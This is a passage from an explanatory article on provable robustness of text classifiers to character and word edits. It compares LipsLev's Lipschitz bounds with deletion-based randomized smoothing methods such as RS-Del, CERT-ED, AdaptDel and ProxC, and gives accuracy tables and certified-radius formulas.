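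Longer texts may be easier to verify because the network adds up evidence from every position, so the margin can grow with the text while $G$ stays the same. On AG-News, the items LipsLev verified at $k=1$ averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others. But length isn't enough by itself. On the long film reviews in IMDB, the most accurate version of the classifier was robust on 67.43%, and LipsLev verified only 31.37%.

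### The price of provable training

Keeping $G$ small makes a classifier much less accurate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared several ways of training on SST-2, using 1,000 held-out texts. Some versions penalized a large $G$ instead of limiting it. The verified figures are presumably for $k=1$.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
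| Weak penalty | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Medium penalty | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Strong penalty | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| LipsLev | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

LipsLev's limit lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points. Always choosing the more common label would give 55.7% accuracy, so the classifier lost about two-thirds of its advantage over that baseline.

The strong penalty produced the highest verified accuracy by making the classifier nearly constant, so that figure means little.

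On the SST-2 test sentences, the corresponding LipsLev classifier had a clean accuracy of 69.95%. A BERT trained against Charmer had about the same accuracy (69.5%) under a one-edit attack. BERT's figure is unproven, but exhaustive search could provide a proof at $k=1$. For short texts and a budget of one edit, BERT with exhaustive search seems a better choice than a provably robust but much less accurate classifier.

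### Why BERT resists this kind of proof

There are several obstacles to applying LipsLev to BERT. BERT is a transformer, a kind of network in which each token's representation draws on those of the other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Attention uses the input both to compute how much weight each token gets and to supply the values it combines. The output can therefore change faster as the input numbers grow, much as the slope of $x^2$ increases with $x$. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no factor to put in the product for $G$.

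Researchers working on images have avoided this problem by modifying the network or by calculating a limit that holds only near one input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that these methods are hard to extend to Levenshtein distance, where an edit can change the length of the input.

The tokenizer is another obstacle, because an edit can change how it splits a word, and a proof would have to bound the effect of every split that could result. A transformer that takes single characters as input avoids this problem, but such transformers have done poorly on some classification tasks.

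### Voting over shortened copies

Another approach, randomized smoothing, treats the classifier as a black box. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of the input, deleting each unit (a character, word or byte) with probability $p$. It then classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. Randomized smoothing began with images, where researchers add random noise to the pixels.

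The proof applies to the voting system, not the original classifier. Edits that disappear in the random deletions can't influence the vote. Suppose the attacker replaces one word, and the same random choices are used to shorten the original and edited texts. The old word and its replacement are then either both deleted or both kept. With probability $p$, both are deleted and the shortened texts are identical. Likewise, a word the attacker inserted disappears from the edited text with probability $p$, and a word the attacker deleted disappears from the original with the same probability.

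With $r$ edits, all of them disappear with probability $p^r$, and the classifier then gives the same answer for both copies. In the remaining $1-p^r$ of cases, at worst every vote for the winning class goes to another class, so the winning share falls by at most $1-p^r$. Huang and colleagues prove the same bound with a longer argument that uses the longest sequence of units the two texts share.

For example, with $p=0.9$ and a winning share of 95%:

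| Edits | Chance that all edits disappear | Winning share is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 48.1% |

With two classes, the winner needs half the votes, so the certified radius is 5. If $\mu$ is the winning share on the original text, the formula is

$$r^\star=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\mu)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

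Even a unanimous vote ($\mu=1$) can't certify more than six edits at $p=0.9$, because $0.9^7$ is less than one half. The paper's main experiment is on malware detection and counts edits in bytes. At deletion rates of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%, the formula allows at most 6, 13, 22 and 68 edits. Huang and colleagues report exactly these values as the median radii, so the votes on a typical file must have been almost unanimous.

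With 99.5% of the bytes removed, the system classified 96.5% of software files correctly, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary classifier. The median certified radius was 137 bytes.

These guarantees are statistical because a text of 100 units has $2^{100}$ possible shortened copies, too many to classify. The program instead classifies a random sample and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the winning label's share of the votes. For text, the usual setting is 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the votes. This requires 5,000 runs of the classifier, and the resulting guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

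### CERT-ED: words instead of characters

In 2024, Huang and colleagues extended the method to text and to more than two classes under the name CERT-ED. With several classes, the winner can lose up to $1-p^r$ of the votes while the runner-up gains as much. If the runner-up starts with a share of $\mu'$, the radius becomes

$$r^\star=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln\!\big(1-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu')\big)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

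The theory also applies to characters, but the researchers counted edits in words in their experiments. They trained RoBERTa on shortened texts from five datasets. The last two, LUN and SatNews, contain reliable and unreliable news. The final column gives the radius for a unanimous vote, calculated from the formula.

| Dataset | Words deleted | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius, in words | Highest possible radius |
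|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

A typical AG-News item has 38 words, so RoBERTa usually classified the topic correctly from about eight of them. Performance dropped most on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment.

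A radius measured in words also gives a guarantee against character-level edits. An edit inside a word changes one word. Adding or removing a space can split a word or join two, which counts as two word edits (one replacement and one insertion or deletion). A radius of two words therefore covers any single character-level edit. On AG-News, at least half of the items had a radius of two or more, and CERT-ED misclassified under 7% of all items. CERT-ED's verified accuracy at $k=1$ must therefore be at least 43%, compared with LipsLev's 38.80%, and its clean accuracy is almost 19 points higher. The guarantee also covers characters from outside the dataset's alphabet, since the replacement word can be anything, but it is statistical and takes thousands of runs.

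Proofs that cover every possible replacement word have a disadvantage in sentiment classification, because they require the label to stay the same even when "good" becomes "terrible". A large radius, measured in replaced words, is more desirable for spam detection than for classifying short opinions.

The voting system also did better against an actual character-level attack. Under DeepWordBug, ordinary RoBERTa stayed correct on 43.5% of AG-News items and 30.0% of IMDB reviews, while CERT-ED with 90% of the words deleted stayed correct on 56.9% and 49.9%. Part of this advantage may come from the test's time limit. The test stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, and attacks on a voting system take longer because each query needs 100 runs of the classifier.

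### Deleting characters

Deleting characters instead of words would match the threat model of Charmer and LipsLev, but it damages the text far more. A reader who can guess the topic of a news item from a fifth of its words could hardly do so from a fifth of its letters. Certifying even one edit requires a deletion probability $p$ of at least 50%, and certifying two requires at least 71%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried it on the same networks they used for LipsLev, with 90% of the characters deleted, which leaves about 11 letters of an average film-review sentence.

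| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Verified, $k=1$ | Verified, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| AG-News | Random deletion | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% |
| SST-2 | LipsLev | 69.95% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| SST-2 | Random deletion | 59.17% | 22.40% | 4.86% |

This comparison is probably unfair to random deletion, because the researchers don't appear to have retrained the networks on shortened text, which the method's developers recommend. The 90% deletion rate is also far higher than a budget of one or two edits requires, so a lower rate might have worked better.

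### Longer texts and cheaper guarantees

Several projects have since improved on CERT-ED, all by extending randomized smoothing. A fixed deletion rate wastes the extra information in long texts, because a 1,000-word review can lose a larger share of its words than a 100-word one and still be clear. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length so that roughly the same number of words remains. If 23 words are enough, it can delete 97.7% of a 1,000-word review. The radius can't exceed 6 at a fixed rate of 90%, but the same formula would allow 29 at 97.7%.

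The proof becomes more complicated because an insertion or deletion changes the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate, so the calculation has to allow for different rates in the original and edited texts. The average certified radius rose by a mean of more than 50% across four datasets, and clean accuracy was at most two points lower than with earlier smoothing methods. The gains were largest for long texts, so the method offers less for single sentences.

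*CluCERT* (2025) also uses smoothing, which it applies to large language models. Its guarantee covers only word replacements, so it does not cover an edit that inserts even one word.

The compute needed for thousands of runs remains a problem, especially for large models. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, run the full procedure only on a small set of sample texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new text, their method, ProxC, makes one shortened copy and approves the label if the classifier's confidence in it is above the threshold. Approval takes one run instead of thousands, although choosing the label still takes 50 in the standard version.

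The table compares ProxC with CERT-ED when the attacker can only insert words or other tokens. It shows the share of texts that each method classified correctly and certified.

| Insertions | CERT-ED | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

ProxC's guarantee is also weaker because it only limits how often ProxC wrongly approves a changed label, averaged over many texts, whereas CERT-ED's guarantee applies to each text. The usual limit is 5% of all texts, including those ProxC doesn't approve. With five insertions, ProxC approved only 4.5% of the texts, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC where occasional errors are tolerable, or as a first check that sends the texts it rejects to the full procedure.
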